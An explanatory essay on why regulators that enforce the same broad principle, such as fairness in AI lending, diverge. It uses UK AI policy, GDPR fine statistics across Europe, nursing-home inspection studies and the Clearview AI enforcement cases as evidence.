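# How the Same Principle Diverges When Many Regulators Enforce It

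## Principles, rules and how enforcement is divided

Laws often contain broad duties, such as a duty to treat people fairly, that several regulators apply separately. Suppose a British bank uses an artificial intelligence (AI) model to score loan applications, and the model turns down a self-employed woman with a clean repayment record. Three public bodies could examine the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, would ask whether the bank used her personal data fairly. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, would ask whether the bank treated her fairly as a customer. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Great Britain's equality body, would ask whether the model discriminated against her.

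The bank could pass one of these tests and fail another. It might explain in plain language which data it will use, collect only what it needs, and still run a model that refuses women more often than men with similar finances.

Fairness means that a system must not treat people unjustifiably badly. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as unjustifiable, and regulators decide it differently. Transparency means that people or regulators must learn enough about a system and its decisions. In the applicant's case, that means learning that a model scored her and roughly what counted against her. Contestability means that she can challenge the refusal and have somebody reconsider it. At a parliamentary hearing, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described a case in which contestability failed. An Uber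 Eats driver could not log on for work because facial recognition software did not recognise his face. He struggled to find any remedy short of going to court, which he could not have afforded without the commission's support.

### Principles and rules

The legislator fixes most of a rule's content before any case arises, as in "drive below 50 km/h". A principle, such as "drive safely", is a broad legal standard that the legislator leaves a regulator or court to interpret in each case.

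Two police officers with working radar guns will agree on whether a driver broke the speed limit. They may well disagree about whether she drove safely, because each has to judge how much the rain, the traffic and the state of her brakes matter. But a careful driver doing 55 on an empty road breaks the limit, while one doing 48 through fog outside a school stays within it. A legislator therefore chooses between a rule such as a speed limit, which will predictably give some wrong results, and a principle such as "drive safely", whose results depend partly on who applies it.

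Most statutes mix principles and rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It contains a principle that organisations must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It also contains a rule that they must normally report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours, a deadline the regulator can check without deciding what fairness means.

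Legislators lean towards principles for technology that changes quickly because a good rule requires knowledge they do not yet have. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) explains that, in rules on advanced AI, thresholds that fit today's leading systems go out of date quickly, while broad definitions cover businesses that pose quite different levels of risk. Amending a rule also takes time. Stephenson pointed out at the committee's hearing that live facial recognition was first used in 2016, and that the government was only now looking into regulating it. Legislators also favour principles, whatever the subject, because they can often agree on the word "fair" when they could never agree on a number.

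William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that data protection law is technology neutral and that its core principles have held up as new products arrived. He also gave two examples of questions those principles leave open. People have a right to have their data deleted, but a developer cannot simply delete what a trained model has absorbed, so someone must decide which blocks or filters are good enough. The law also requires organisations to use no more data than they need, but a model with less data can be more biased. Both questions bear on the loan. For instance, a bank that holds no information about its applicants' ethnicity will find it hard to check whether its model refuses some ethnic groups more often.

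When the EU's legislators adopted the GDPR in 2016, they could not have written rules on these points without answering questions about products that did not yet exist. They chose a principle instead, which postponed those questions. Where several regulators share the principle, each of them has to answer the questions separately.

### Who enforces, and who can overrule whom

Legislatures divide enforcement by territory, sector or layer of government. The choice determines whether anyone can step in when two regulators disagree.

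The EU divides the enforcement of data protection law by territory. Each member state has a data protection authority, an independent public body that investigates complaints and can impose fines. Germany also has regional ones. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main establishment becomes the lead authority, which runs the case and consults the other authorities concerned. This arrangement is called the one-stop-shop. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the heads of the national authorities, issues guidelines and settles disputes between the authorities.

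No national authority can overrule another. The French authority can object to a draft decision from the Irish one, but cannot replace it with its own. If they fail to agree, the EDPB votes, and its decision binds both. National courts review the authorities' decisions, and the Court of Justice of the EU makes the final ruling on what the GDPR means. These arrangements deal mainly with cross-border cases. If a Spanish bank refuses a loan to a Spanish customer, the Spanish authority will normally decide alone. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities are responsible for most systems and the European Commission for general-purpose models.

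In Britain, at least 13 regulators have remits that touch AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Some remits follow an industry and others cut across all of them. Malcolm described the ICO as a whole-economy regulator, covering any point in the AI supply chain where someone processes personal data. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the same hearing that Ofcom can regulate AI only where firms deploy it in the sectors Parliament has assigned to the regulator. The bank in the example answers to both kinds of regulator, the FCA because it is a bank, and the ICO and EHRC because it handles personal data and serves the public.

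None of the three can overrule the others, and Britain has no equivalent of the EDPB to settle disputes between them. Ministers can write to regulators but cannot reverse their decisions in individual cases. The appeal routes are also separate at first. A firm challenging an ICO fine goes to the First-tier Tribunal, one challenging an FCA penalty goes to the Upper Tribunal, and discrimination claims over services go to the county court. In England, all three routes meet only at the Court of Appeal, which few cases reach.

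The British regulators also tend to act after an AI product is released. Neither the ICO nor the EHRC can veto a product before then, as Malcolm and Stephenson confirmed. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that in most areas regulators check compliance after release, as they do for other technologies (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). So separate institutions work out what a principle means case by case, once the systems are in use.

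In the United States, federal and state bodies can act against the same company over the same conduct in the same place. Federal law forbids discrimination in lending, and several federal agencies enforce it. Many states also have fair-lending laws, which the state's attorney general can enforce. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject altogether. Lawyers call this preemption. Preemption does not give federal agencies a general power to reverse a state attorney general's decisions. Where federal law does not preempt state law, a lender has to comply with both.

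Courts decide how enforcement is divided between federal and state authorities. In the leading case, *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), New York's attorney general wanted to find out whether national banks were discriminating in their lending, and the federal bank regulator maintained that only it could enforce fair-lending laws against them. The Supreme Court held that the state could sue national banks under its own fair-lending law but could not demand their records on its own authority. The judgment settled who may act, but it did not make the two levels of government agree on what counts as discrimination.

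These arrangements also differ in whether the regulators interpret the same law. European data protection authorities all interpret the GDPR, so if the Irish and French authorities disagree about fairness, at least one of them has misread it, and another body can tell them which. American federal and state bodies interpret laws written by different legislatures, and British regulators interpret different statutes that share some vocabulary. The ICO and the EHRC may therefore both be right when the ICO clears the bank's loan model and the EHRC objects to it.

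### The UK's five principles

In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government tried to lay five common principles over this patchwork. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust. They should be as transparent and explainable as the context requires, and they should treat people fairly. Somebody should govern each system and be accountable for what it does, and people should be able to contest its decisions and obtain redress.

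Ministers decided against following the EU's model of a general AI statute with a single regulator. According to the law firm CMS in *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, ministers thought this would hold back innovation and make it harder to respond quickly and proportionately to new technology. Instead, existing regulators would apply the principles, which Parliament would not put into law.

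In February 2024, the UK government issued guidance for regulators, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles*, which was permissive even for guidance. The principles are "voluntary", and how regulators consider them is "ultimately at regulators' discretion". They do not supersede existing legislation, and some may not be relevant to a particular regulator. The government suggested that each regulator develop a description of fairness that fits its own remit, or point to one it already has. For contestability, regulators could encourage firms "where appropriate" to tell users how to challenge a decision. The government also encouraged regulators to promote understanding of the principles rather than prescribe step-by-step processes, which mildly discouraged them from turning the principles into rules.

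The drafters saw the risk of inconsistency. They recommended joint guidance where remits overlap and set up a central team in the technology department to support coherence. For cases that cut across remits, they advised regulators to seek a common definition of each principle or explain how and why their definitions differ. The second option is a concession, because a regulator that explains its departure from the others has still followed the guidance.

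The principles have no legal force, so no regulator can penalise the bank for breaching the white paper's version of fairness. The ICO would rely on the UK GDPR, the version of the EU law that Britain kept after leaving. The FCA would rely on financial services law and its own handbook, and the EHRC on the Equality Act 2010. "Fairness" in the British framework covers several legal duties that Parliament and the regulators wrote at different times for different purposes.

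In early 2024 ministers asked 13 regulators how they were applying the principles, and published the replies that May. A legal commentary on LexBlog summarises several of them. The FCA said its existing framework already supported the principles. The ICO matched the principles to those in data protection law, and to that law's obligations and rights. The EHRC supported the principles and stressed its unique role on fairness, but warned that a budget unchanged at £17.1 million since 2016 limited what it could do. Ofcom, by comparison, reported having over 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI.

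The commentary on LexBlog finds significant alignment in these replies and advises companies that they will not need separate actions for each regulator. CMS is more cautious, rating the UK a medium risk because regulators will enforce but may be inconsistent in how or when they do so. Neither assessment rests on decided cases. The replies were strategy documents, in which regulators can easily endorse the same five headings, and agreement at that level is little help in predicting what would happen to the loan applicant.

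### The framework at the end of 2026

The framework has survived a change of government and much criticism. Labour came to power in July 2024 promising legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but otherwise kept the non-statutory approach. CMS still described the five principles as current policy in spring 2026, and Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the British regime is "primarily sector-led". Ministers have since asked more of the regulators but have not given them any common interpretation. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle wrote to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan and report on its progress every year.

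The most serious challenge came in September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused", complained that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation, and asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told another parliamentary committee that common international principles should come before further national legislation; there is no timetable for an AI Bill.

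Parliament has been adding powers over AI. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains that ministers can make regulations on illegal AI-generated content under the Crime and Policing Act. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. Neither measure has much to do with a bank's lending model.

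A duty that Parliament has placed on the ICO comes closer. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations leave decisions entirely to machines in more circumstances, requires the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Malcolm told the committee that the code would gather existing guidance in one place and explain what safeguards might look like in practice. That should move the ICO's version of the principles some way towards rules, but the FCA and the EHRC will still judge the same loan under their own laws.

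## What counts as divergence and where it comes from

Divergence is a difference between regulators' decisions under the same principle on the same or closely similar facts. If the ICO clears the bank's loan model and the EHRC objects to it, the ICO may have seen different evidence, read fairness more narrowly, or applied a statute with a different test. The two outcomes alone do not show why the decisions differ, so to measure divergence, a researcher has to establish at what point the regulators began to differ and whether they had a good reason.

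### The stages of enforcement

Enforcement of the same principle can differ between regulators at any of six stages. A regulator first decides whether to open a case. It then works out what the principle requires, decides whether the firm breached it, chooses a remedy and, if the remedy is a fine, sets the amount. If the firm appeals, a court decides whether the result stands.

Suppose the rejected applicant could complain to ten regulators that all enforce the same fairness principle. Three have a backlog and never open a case. One opens a case but closes it, holding that fairness concerns only how the bank collected her data. The other six examine the model's results, and five find that it refused women without justification. Two of the five order the bank to retrain the model. The other three impose fines of €20,000, €100,000 and €2 million, and a court annuls the largest because the regulator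 never let the bank reply to the evidence.

Five of the ten regulators found a breach, all of them among the six that looked at the results. The applicant cares about all ten, since a regulator that never opens her case does nothing for her. A lawyer who wants to know whether regulators understand fairness the same way would leave out the three with a backlog, because they formed no view of it. Those three are also the hardest to count, because regulators publish their decisions far more often than the complaints they set aside.

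Inspectors who agree that a violation exists may still disagree about whether it has been corrected. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, describe an American study in which state teams and independent teams inspected the same nursing homes. Four months later, the teams returned to check the violations that both had found. The state teams judged that the homes had corrected 96% of these violations, while the independent teams put the figure at 71%.

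The same outcome can also hide a disagreement about the principle. Two regulators may fine the bank the same amount, one because its privacy notice was unclear and the other because its model disadvantaged women. If a bank with a clear notice used the same model, only the second regulator would have reason to fine it.

### Level differences, noise and justified variation

One regulator may be consistently stricter than another, which is a level difference. Decisions may also vary without any pattern, which is noise. And regulators may differ for a good reason, such as different facts, greater harm or a different statutory duty.

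Suppose two regulators, A and B, judge the same ten loan files. A finds breaches in eight, and B finds breaches in three of those eight. A has a lower threshold for finding a breach, so the disagreement is a level difference. The test for a level difference is whether one regulator is stricter on average across cases that both have judged.

Suppose instead that A and B each find breaches in five files, but only two of those files are the same. Their averages match, yet they disagree about six of the ten files. A researcher could give both regulators the same files again some months later, with the names changed. If A reverses several of its own answers, its decisions contain noise. If A and B both repeat their earlier answers, each has a stable reading of the principle and the readings differ. A court can settle that difference by ruling on what the principle means, but such a ruling won't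 stop an official from deciding the same case differently on another day.

Justified variation should disappear when the researcher removes the reason for it. If the EHRC objects to the model and the ICO does not, the researcher can ask how the ICO's staff would decide the case under the Equality Act. If they would also object, the statutes explain the difference. A regulator may also say that it set a low fine because the firm cooperated. That explanation is credible if the regulator gave similar reductions to other firms that cooperated as much.

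Readers cannot use published totals to tell these possibilities apart, because regulators receive different cases. The table shows two imaginary authorities, North and South, with 100 complaints each. North's are mostly serious and South's are mostly minor.

| Authority | Serious complaints | Minor complaints | Breaches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80, breach in 60% | 20, breach in 10% | 50 |
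| South, as strict as North | 20, breach in 60% | 80, breach in 10% | 20 |
| South, stricter than North | 20, breach in 90% | 80, breach in 40% | 50 |

North looks more than twice as strict as South when the two authorities apply identical standards, and their totals are equal when South is much stricter with both kinds of complaint. Fine totals under the GDPR are misleading in the same way, because a few countries host most of the large technology companies. Researchers can adjust for a firm's size or sector, but rarely for everything the regulator saw in the case file.

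When several regulators judge the same conduct, differences in the facts cannot explain differences in the outcome. European data protection authorities have occasionally produced such matched cases by examining the same product separately. If an office instead assigns files to its officials at random, each official should receive about the same mix over time, so a lasting gap in their averages shows that one is stricter. Noise is harder to detect this way because only one official sees each file. Two officials who each find a breach in half their cases might disagree about most of them if both judged the same files.

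Legislatures never divide cases between regulators at random, so random assignment is mainly useful for studying officials within one regulator, as in some research on bank examiners. In a study published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Elias and Ho combined random assignment with matched cases in King County, which includes Seattle. Food inspectors spent one day a week for sixteen weeks with a randomly chosen colleague, and each scored health code violations independently. They disagreed nearly 60% of the time when looking at identical conditions.

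### Measuring disagreement

Suppose that n regulators judge the same case and k of them find a breach. The chance that two regulators picked at random disagree is

2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)).

The n regulators form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A pair disagrees when one regulator found a breach and the other did not. Since k regulators found a breach and n − k did not, k(n − k) pairs disagree. Dividing this by the total number of pairs gives the formula.

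Ten regulators form 45 pairs. If five find a breach and five don't, 25 pairs disagree, or 56%. If nine find a breach, the tenth disagrees with each of them, so 9 pairs disagree, or 20%. If each regulator decided by coin toss, half the pairs would disagree on average, so an even split produces about as much disagreement as chance.

A low rate of disagreement can also mislead. Braithwaite and Braithwaite point out that if two inspectors each pass 90% of homes at random, both will pass the same 81% of homes. Both will also fail 1%, so they will disagree on only 18%. A researcher should therefore compare the observed disagreement with what chance would produce at the same pass rate.

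For fines, the simplest measure is the highest divided by the lowest. The fines of €20,000 and €2 million in the example give a ratio of 100. If one regulator imposes no fine, the ratio is undefined. Substituting €1 for zero would give a ratio of two million, but the €1 is arbitrary. It is better to state how many regulators imposed no fine and calculate the ratio among the rest. The ratio also tends to grow with the number of regulators, since an extra fine can widen the range but never narrow it.

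### Why regulators diverge

Open wording is the most obvious cause of divergence. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, argues that a principle gives certainty only when regulators, firms and tribunals share an understanding of it, forming what she calls an interpretive community. Her example is the London Stock Exchange's junior market, whose written rules did not specify how many shares a company had to offer the public, though in practice the exchange wanted at least 10%. Advisers who worked there regularly knew this, but an outsider could not have learned it from the rules. If several regulators enforce one principle, each can develop its own unwritten threshold.

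Different statutory aims can also cause divergence, because each regulator interprets an open-ended word in light of its own statute's purpose, as the ICO and the EHRC would with the loan model.

A regulator's resources and expertise affect which breaches it finds. Black cites work by Howell Jackson, who found that the United States spent far more than Britain on enforcing financial regulation, even after adjusting for market size. One American nursing-home administrator told Braithwaite and Braithwaite that nurses on an inspection team find nursing violations and pharmacists find pharmacy violations. Similarly, a team of lawyers will probably find fault with the bank's privacy notice, and a team of statisticians with its model. The EHRC's frozen budget and Ofcom's hundred technology experts suggest that British regulators would bring different skills to an AI case.

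Local incentives can make a regulator lenient. London and New York competed for financial business in the 2000s, and Black describes principles-based regulation as a weapon in that competition. She also observes that regulators become cautious where politicians give little support to tough enforcement.

Procedural law and the courts influence decisions from the start. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, could impose penalties itself, and the courts played a minimal role. Many other British regulators had to prosecute in a magistrates' court to obtain any formal sanction. A regulator that must prove every case in court has reason to open only those it expects to win. According to Black, regulators also look to a provision's purpose when interpreting it and may use a case to send a message to an industry, while lawyers expect settled methods of interpretation. A finding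 that makes sense to the regulator may therefore fail on appeal.

Open wording is the only one of these causes that is specific to principles. The others can also lead regulators to enforce a precise rule differently. According to Black's account of David Kershaw's research, the American and British accounting provisions relevant to the collapse of Enron, the American energy company, were almost identical, but people applied them differently in the two systems.

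### Do principles diverge more than rules?

Vague words seem likely to produce more disagreement than precise ones, and the economic theory of rules gives this some support. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from principles, which he calls standards, by when they get their content. Rules usually take more effort to write, while standards usually take more effort to apply because everybody who uses one has to work out what it means. Ten regulators applying a new principle may therefore reach ten different answers. Once one regulator has decided and the others follow its decision, the principle starts to function as a rule.

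Kaplow's argument concerns costs, and he did not measure how often decision-makers agree. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) also treats precision separately from timing. A speed limit and a tax code are both rules, though the tax code is far more detailed.

Black shows why that difference matters by comparing three ways to regulate how quickly a stockbroker carries out customers' orders. A bright-line rule requires the firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. A principle requires it to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. A detailed rule sets a one-day limit but adds definitions, conditions and exceptions. Two inspectors will almost always agree about the bright-line rule, though a firm can evade it by combining small orders into large ones. The detailed rule closes some loopholes, but each new condition also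 needs interpreting and may conflict with another. Black concludes that beyond a certain point, adding precision does not increase certainty.

Two experiments suggest that even clear rules leave room for disagreement. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024) describes an experiment in which 61 US federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. Some were randomly assigned a rule for choosing which state's law applied, and others a standard. The experiment found at best weak evidence that the rule constrained judges more, though with only 61 judges it could have missed a moderate effect. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to follow the traditional rule, which points to the law of the place where the accident happened, so a shared habit filled in what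 the standard left open. In the King County trial, inspectors had a written health code but still disagreed about how to interpret it and how serious the risks were.

### The nursing-home comparison

The best-known evidence against the common belief that broad standards are applied less consistently than detailed rules comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards, including one that homes should provide a "homelike environment". Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected inspectors to apply them inconsistently. American inspectors had over 500 federal standards to check by 1986, and most had more than a thousand regulations to check once state requirements were included.

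The Australian researchers tested 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An official team of two or three inspectors visited each home, and a senior nurse inspected it separately at the same time. Each side rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, without knowing the other's ratings. The researchers told the nurses to favour homes with problems, since these offered more chances to disagree. The chosen homes met 18 standards on average, compared with 23 for homes generally.

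The reliability of total scores was 0.93 before the two sides conferred and 0.96 afterwards, where 1 means perfect consistency. On the homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes before conferring and 94% afterwards. Their disagreements came from different information as often as from different interpretation. Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare these results with three American studies.

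| Inspectors | Homes | Time between visits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian team and independent nurse | 50 | None | Reliability of 0.93 for total scores |
| State and independent teams, New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the violations |
| Two state teams, Tennessee | 21 | One day | Second team cited 25% of the regulations the first had cited |
| State and federal teams, Wisconsin | 20 | 30.5 days on average | Teams agreed on 8% of the violations |

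Their explanation is that nobody can check a thousand regulations. One American inspector said of the state's own regulations, "We use 10 percent of them repeatedly." American teams often formed an overall impression of a home and then searched the rulebook for something to cite, so the result depended on how hard they searched. They marked the remaining standards as met without discussing them. Australian teams discussed all 31 standards, listed the evidence for and against each, and explained every rating to the home's managers. Most managers also knew the standards well, since 93% of directors of nursing had taken a course on them.

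The figures exaggerate the contrast, however, because the American percentages count only violations, whereas the Australian score also counts agreement that a home is doing well. Suppose two American teams each cite 10 of 500 standards and have five in common. They agree on 490 of the 500 standards, or 98%, but on only five of the 15 that at least one team cited, or 33%.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite cite two other results that allow a fairer comparison. Wisconsin researchers wrote their own test with just 11 criteria, and teams of two applied it to nine homes with a reliability of 0.78. British researchers tested detailed checklists in 48 residential care homes and found a reliability of 0.38, which rose to 0.67 when they kept only the most reliable items. The British inspections were four weeks apart, so some homes may have changed between them. Even so, both results suggest that a short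 list improves reliability.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that their hypothesis "may simply not be true", since all the samples were small and the designs flawed. Two other reservations matter more for regulators. The Australian inspectors in each test came from the same state, and the researchers' fieldwork suggested serious inconsistency between states. The inspectors may also have agreed partly because they did not look very hard. To check whether residents controlled their own money, inspectors asked about the home's procedures and spoke to residents, but did not audit the accounts. An audit might have uncovered fraud and led them to disagree. American inspectors, who watched staff hand out medicines, often found error rates of 10% or more that Australian inspectors missed.

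### Whether the result applies to AI

The Australian result shows that broad standards can produce consistent decisions when inspectors share training, discuss every standard and work in one system. The ICO, the FCA and the EHRC have separate staff and statutes, so they are more like inspectors from different Australian states than like the pairs who scored 0.93. The researchers suspected serious inconsistency between states.

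The method also relied on asking residents what they experienced, which could work for some questions about AI. An inspector can ask the rejected loan applicant whether she understood the bank's explanation, and a second inspector will probably hear a similar answer. But the applicant cannot tell whether the model refuses women more often than similar men, because the pattern appears only across thousands of applications. Regulators that only check whether the bank has a fairness policy may agree easily, but if one of them tests the model, it may find something the others missed.

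Making the law more precise does not remove that problem. Since July 2023, New York City has required certain employers that use automated hiring tools to commission and publish bias audits. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the audits cover only race and gender, and measure only whether a tool selects some groups less often. This requirement is much more specific than a general duty of fairness. Yet when the state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies, they found 17 potential violations where the city's enforcement agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

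The gap is not a fair estimate of how two ordinary regulators would differ, because the auditors were checking the agency's work and had every reason to look harder. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. A more precise definition of bias would not have prevented these failures to detect violations.

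## How European data protection authorities apply one law

Authorities in 30 European countries enforce the GDPR, and their records on fines differ by factors of hundreds or more. Much of that spread comes from which cases they receive and how they count them. When several authorities have judged the same conduct, they have mostly agreed that it was unlawful but disagreed about the penalty.

### Fines by country

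According to *Data Protection Day* (2025) by noyb, an Austrian non-profit that brings complaints under the GDPR, only 1.3% of the cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. noyb used EDPB statistics and counted both complaints and investigations that authorities opened themselves. The Slovak authority fined in 6.84% of its cases and the Dutch authority in 0.03%.

The fines listed in EDPB (2026) for 2025 total 2,161 and are worth about €1.16 billion. The Slovak authority imposed 542 of them, Germany's federal and regional authorities together imposed 499, and the Irish authority imposed four. The table shows some of these figures alongside noyb's rates for the earlier period.

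| Country | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Fines in 2025 | Total in 2025 | Average fine in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 542 | €0.47 million | €865 |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | 81 | €0.78 million | €9,700 |
| Greece | 2.65% | 24 | €1.58 million | €66,000 |
| Germany | Between 0.26% and 2.54% | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Ireland | 0.26% | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
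| Poland | 0.18% | 32 | €15.3 million | €479,000 |
| France | 0.10% | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Netherlands | 0.03% | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |

A country's rank depends heavily on which measure is used. France had the second-lowest rate of fines in noyb's analysis but the second-highest total in 2025. The average Irish fine was about 150,000 times the average Slovak one, a gap that different readings of the same law cannot plausibly explain.

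Most of the difference in amounts comes from where companies are based. Almost all of the Irish total was a single €530 million fine on TikTok for sending European users' data to China, which TikTok is appealing, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued*. Without that fine, the Irish total would have been €773,000, slightly less than Bulgaria's. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft also have their European bases in Ireland, so the Irish authority handles the largest cases under the one-stop-shop. Luxembourg's authority, which is responsible for Amazon, imposed an average of €124 million a year between 2018 and 2023 but only €216,061 in 2025. It is much more likely that the cases it decided changed than that it suddenly became less strict.

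The Irish authority's fines averaged €476 million a year over six years, according to the campaign group noyb, or €2.86 billion in total. The group gives the authority little credit for this, pointing out that the EDPB had to intervene in noyb's two biggest cases against Meta before the authority fined the company almost €1.6 billion. It maintains that not much would be left without that sum, but by its own figures about €1.3 billion would remain, more than all 30 countries imposed in 2025.

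The rates are also hard to compare because two countries may define a "case" differently. Suppose two authorities each impose ten fines a year. One logs every email from an unhappy customer and records 10,000 cases, while the other logs only formal complaints and records 500. Their rates would be 0.1% and 2%, even though they might treat every serious complaint identically. A complaint about a foreign company can also add to the case count in one country but lead to a fine in another.

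Critics of low fine rates also tend to treat a fine as the only real result. noyb compares the 378 fines that followed 15,128 complaints in Spain in 2022 with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued there that year. But a complaint is an allegation that an official still has to investigate, whereas a speeding ticket is issued after the speed has been measured. The ticket figure also leaves out drivers the police stopped and let off.

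An authority that finds a breach can issue a reprimand or an order instead of a fine, and neither would raise its country's rate of fines. In 2025, according to the EDPB, the Belgian authority reprimanded Google for refusing to remove two links from its search results. The Danish authority reprimanded the public broadcaster for making people give their names to open a streaming account. The Austrian authority ordered the removal of unnecessary tracking cookies from Microsoft software used in schools.

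In Denmark, courts set the amount of data protection fines. The Danish authority proposed a fine of about €200,700 for a furniture company that broke the limits on storing personal data. A district court imposed about €13,300 because it considered only the company's turnover, not the whole group's. The High Court consulted the Court of Justice and then raised the fine to the level the authority had proposed. A table in the EDPB's annual report lists Denmark's total fines for 2025 as €13,300, although the report also describes the increase. The report gives two totals for all countries, which differ by €15 million.

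Some of the gap between countries remains after these corrections. Neither Poland nor Slovakia hosts many large technology companies, yet the Slovak rate was 38 times the Polish one. Dividing Poland's case count by ten, to allow for looser counting, would still leave a factor of nearly four. The most likely explanation is that authorities differ in how readily they impose fines. An authority that issues hundreds of fines averaging €865 may be using them where another would send a reprimand. Funding seems to explain less than one might expect, since the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant rise in its fines.

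Individual cases allow a closer but still rough comparison. In 2025 the EDPB recorded fines on three banks that had failed to protect customers' data: €25,000 for the Bank of Cyprus, €120,000 for the National Bank of Greece and €1.8 million for S-Bank in Finland. The highest fine was 72 times the lowest, but the banks differ in size and their failures differed in kind. The Finnish case concerned a weakness in the service that checks customers' identity, and the Greek authority also found that the National Bank of Greece had mishandled a customer's request for access to data.

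A German case from the same year closely resembles that of the rejected loan applicant. A finance company used an algorithm that rejected credit card applications from people with good credit ratings, and it did not properly explain the refusals when the applicants asked. The Hamburg authority fined the company €492,000. It would take a case decided by several authorities to show whether the Dutch or Slovak authority would have done the same.

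### Clearview AI

The best example is Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the web without consent and sells access to a facial recognition database built from them. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* describes coordinated complaints that campaign groups filed on 27 May 2021. Privacy International complained to the British and French authorities, and partner groups filed similar complaints in Italy, Greece and Austria. They argued that Clearview had no legal basis for using people's faces and had broken principles including transparency. The British complaint relied on the UK GDPR but made the same arguments.

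Clearview had no office in the EU, so it had no lead authority and each regulator decided alone. Several regulators later did the same with ChatGPT at first.

| Authority | First decision | Breach? | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | December 2021 | Yes | €20 million in October 2022, then €5.2 million in May 2023 |
| Italy | February 2022 | Yes | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | Yes | £7.55 million |
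| Greece | July 2022 | Yes | €20 million |
| Austria | May 2023 | Yes | None |

All five authorities found a breach, so none of the ten pairs disagreed on that question. Four eventually imposed a fine and one did not, so four of the pairs (40%) disagreed about whether to fine.

The second figure depends on when one counts. The French authority first ordered Clearview to stop and to delete its data within two months, and fined the company only after it ignored the order. In their first decisions, three authorities fined Clearview and two did not, so six of the ten pairs disagree, or 60%. The British fine was worth roughly €9 million, so the largest initial fine was a little over twice the smallest. The ICO had proposed just over £17 million six months before its decision, so its proposed and final fines were about as far apart as the final British and Italian fines.

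The five authorities' agreement that Clearview breached the law is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. If each authority independently had an 80% chance of finding a breach in a case like this, all five would find one about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even though any two would disagree in 32% of such cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The actual decisions were not independent, since the authorities received similar arguments and the Austrian one decided last, with four earlier findings against Clearview on record.

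The Clearview case was also legally easy, because the company took sensitive data without consent from people who had no dealings with it. A bank that scores its own customers would be a harder case. It has at least some legitimate reason to use their data, so the authorities would have to decide whether it used the data fairly.

The choice of penalty was less settled, even inside one authority. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) reports, citing two people familiar with the case, that the Greek authority had considered a reprimand. It chose a €20 million fine for the symbolism and did not expect Clearview to pay. If it had chosen the reprimand, the disagreement about fining would have risen from 40% to 60%, with no change in the facts or in anyone's interpretation of the law.

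In September 2024 the Dutch authority also found a breach and fined Clearview €30.5 million. Adding it to the other five authorities leaves disagreement on breach at 0% and lowers disagreement on fining to 33% (5 of 15 pairs). The fine exceeds the €20 million that Privacy International and Solomon both describe as the maximum, which suggests that the authorities applied the ceiling differently. The Dutch authority also warned organisations in the Netherlands against using Clearview and began looking into whether Clearview's directors were personally liable.

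Overall fining rates would have predicted the Clearview fines poorly. The Dutch and French authorities had the lowest rates in noyb's analysis, yet the Dutch authority imposed the largest fine on Clearview and the French authority fined it twice. The Austrian authority, which issued 58 fines in 2025, did not fine Clearview. This case offers little evidence that some authorities are consistently stricter than others, but one company is far too few to distinguish consistent differences from chance.

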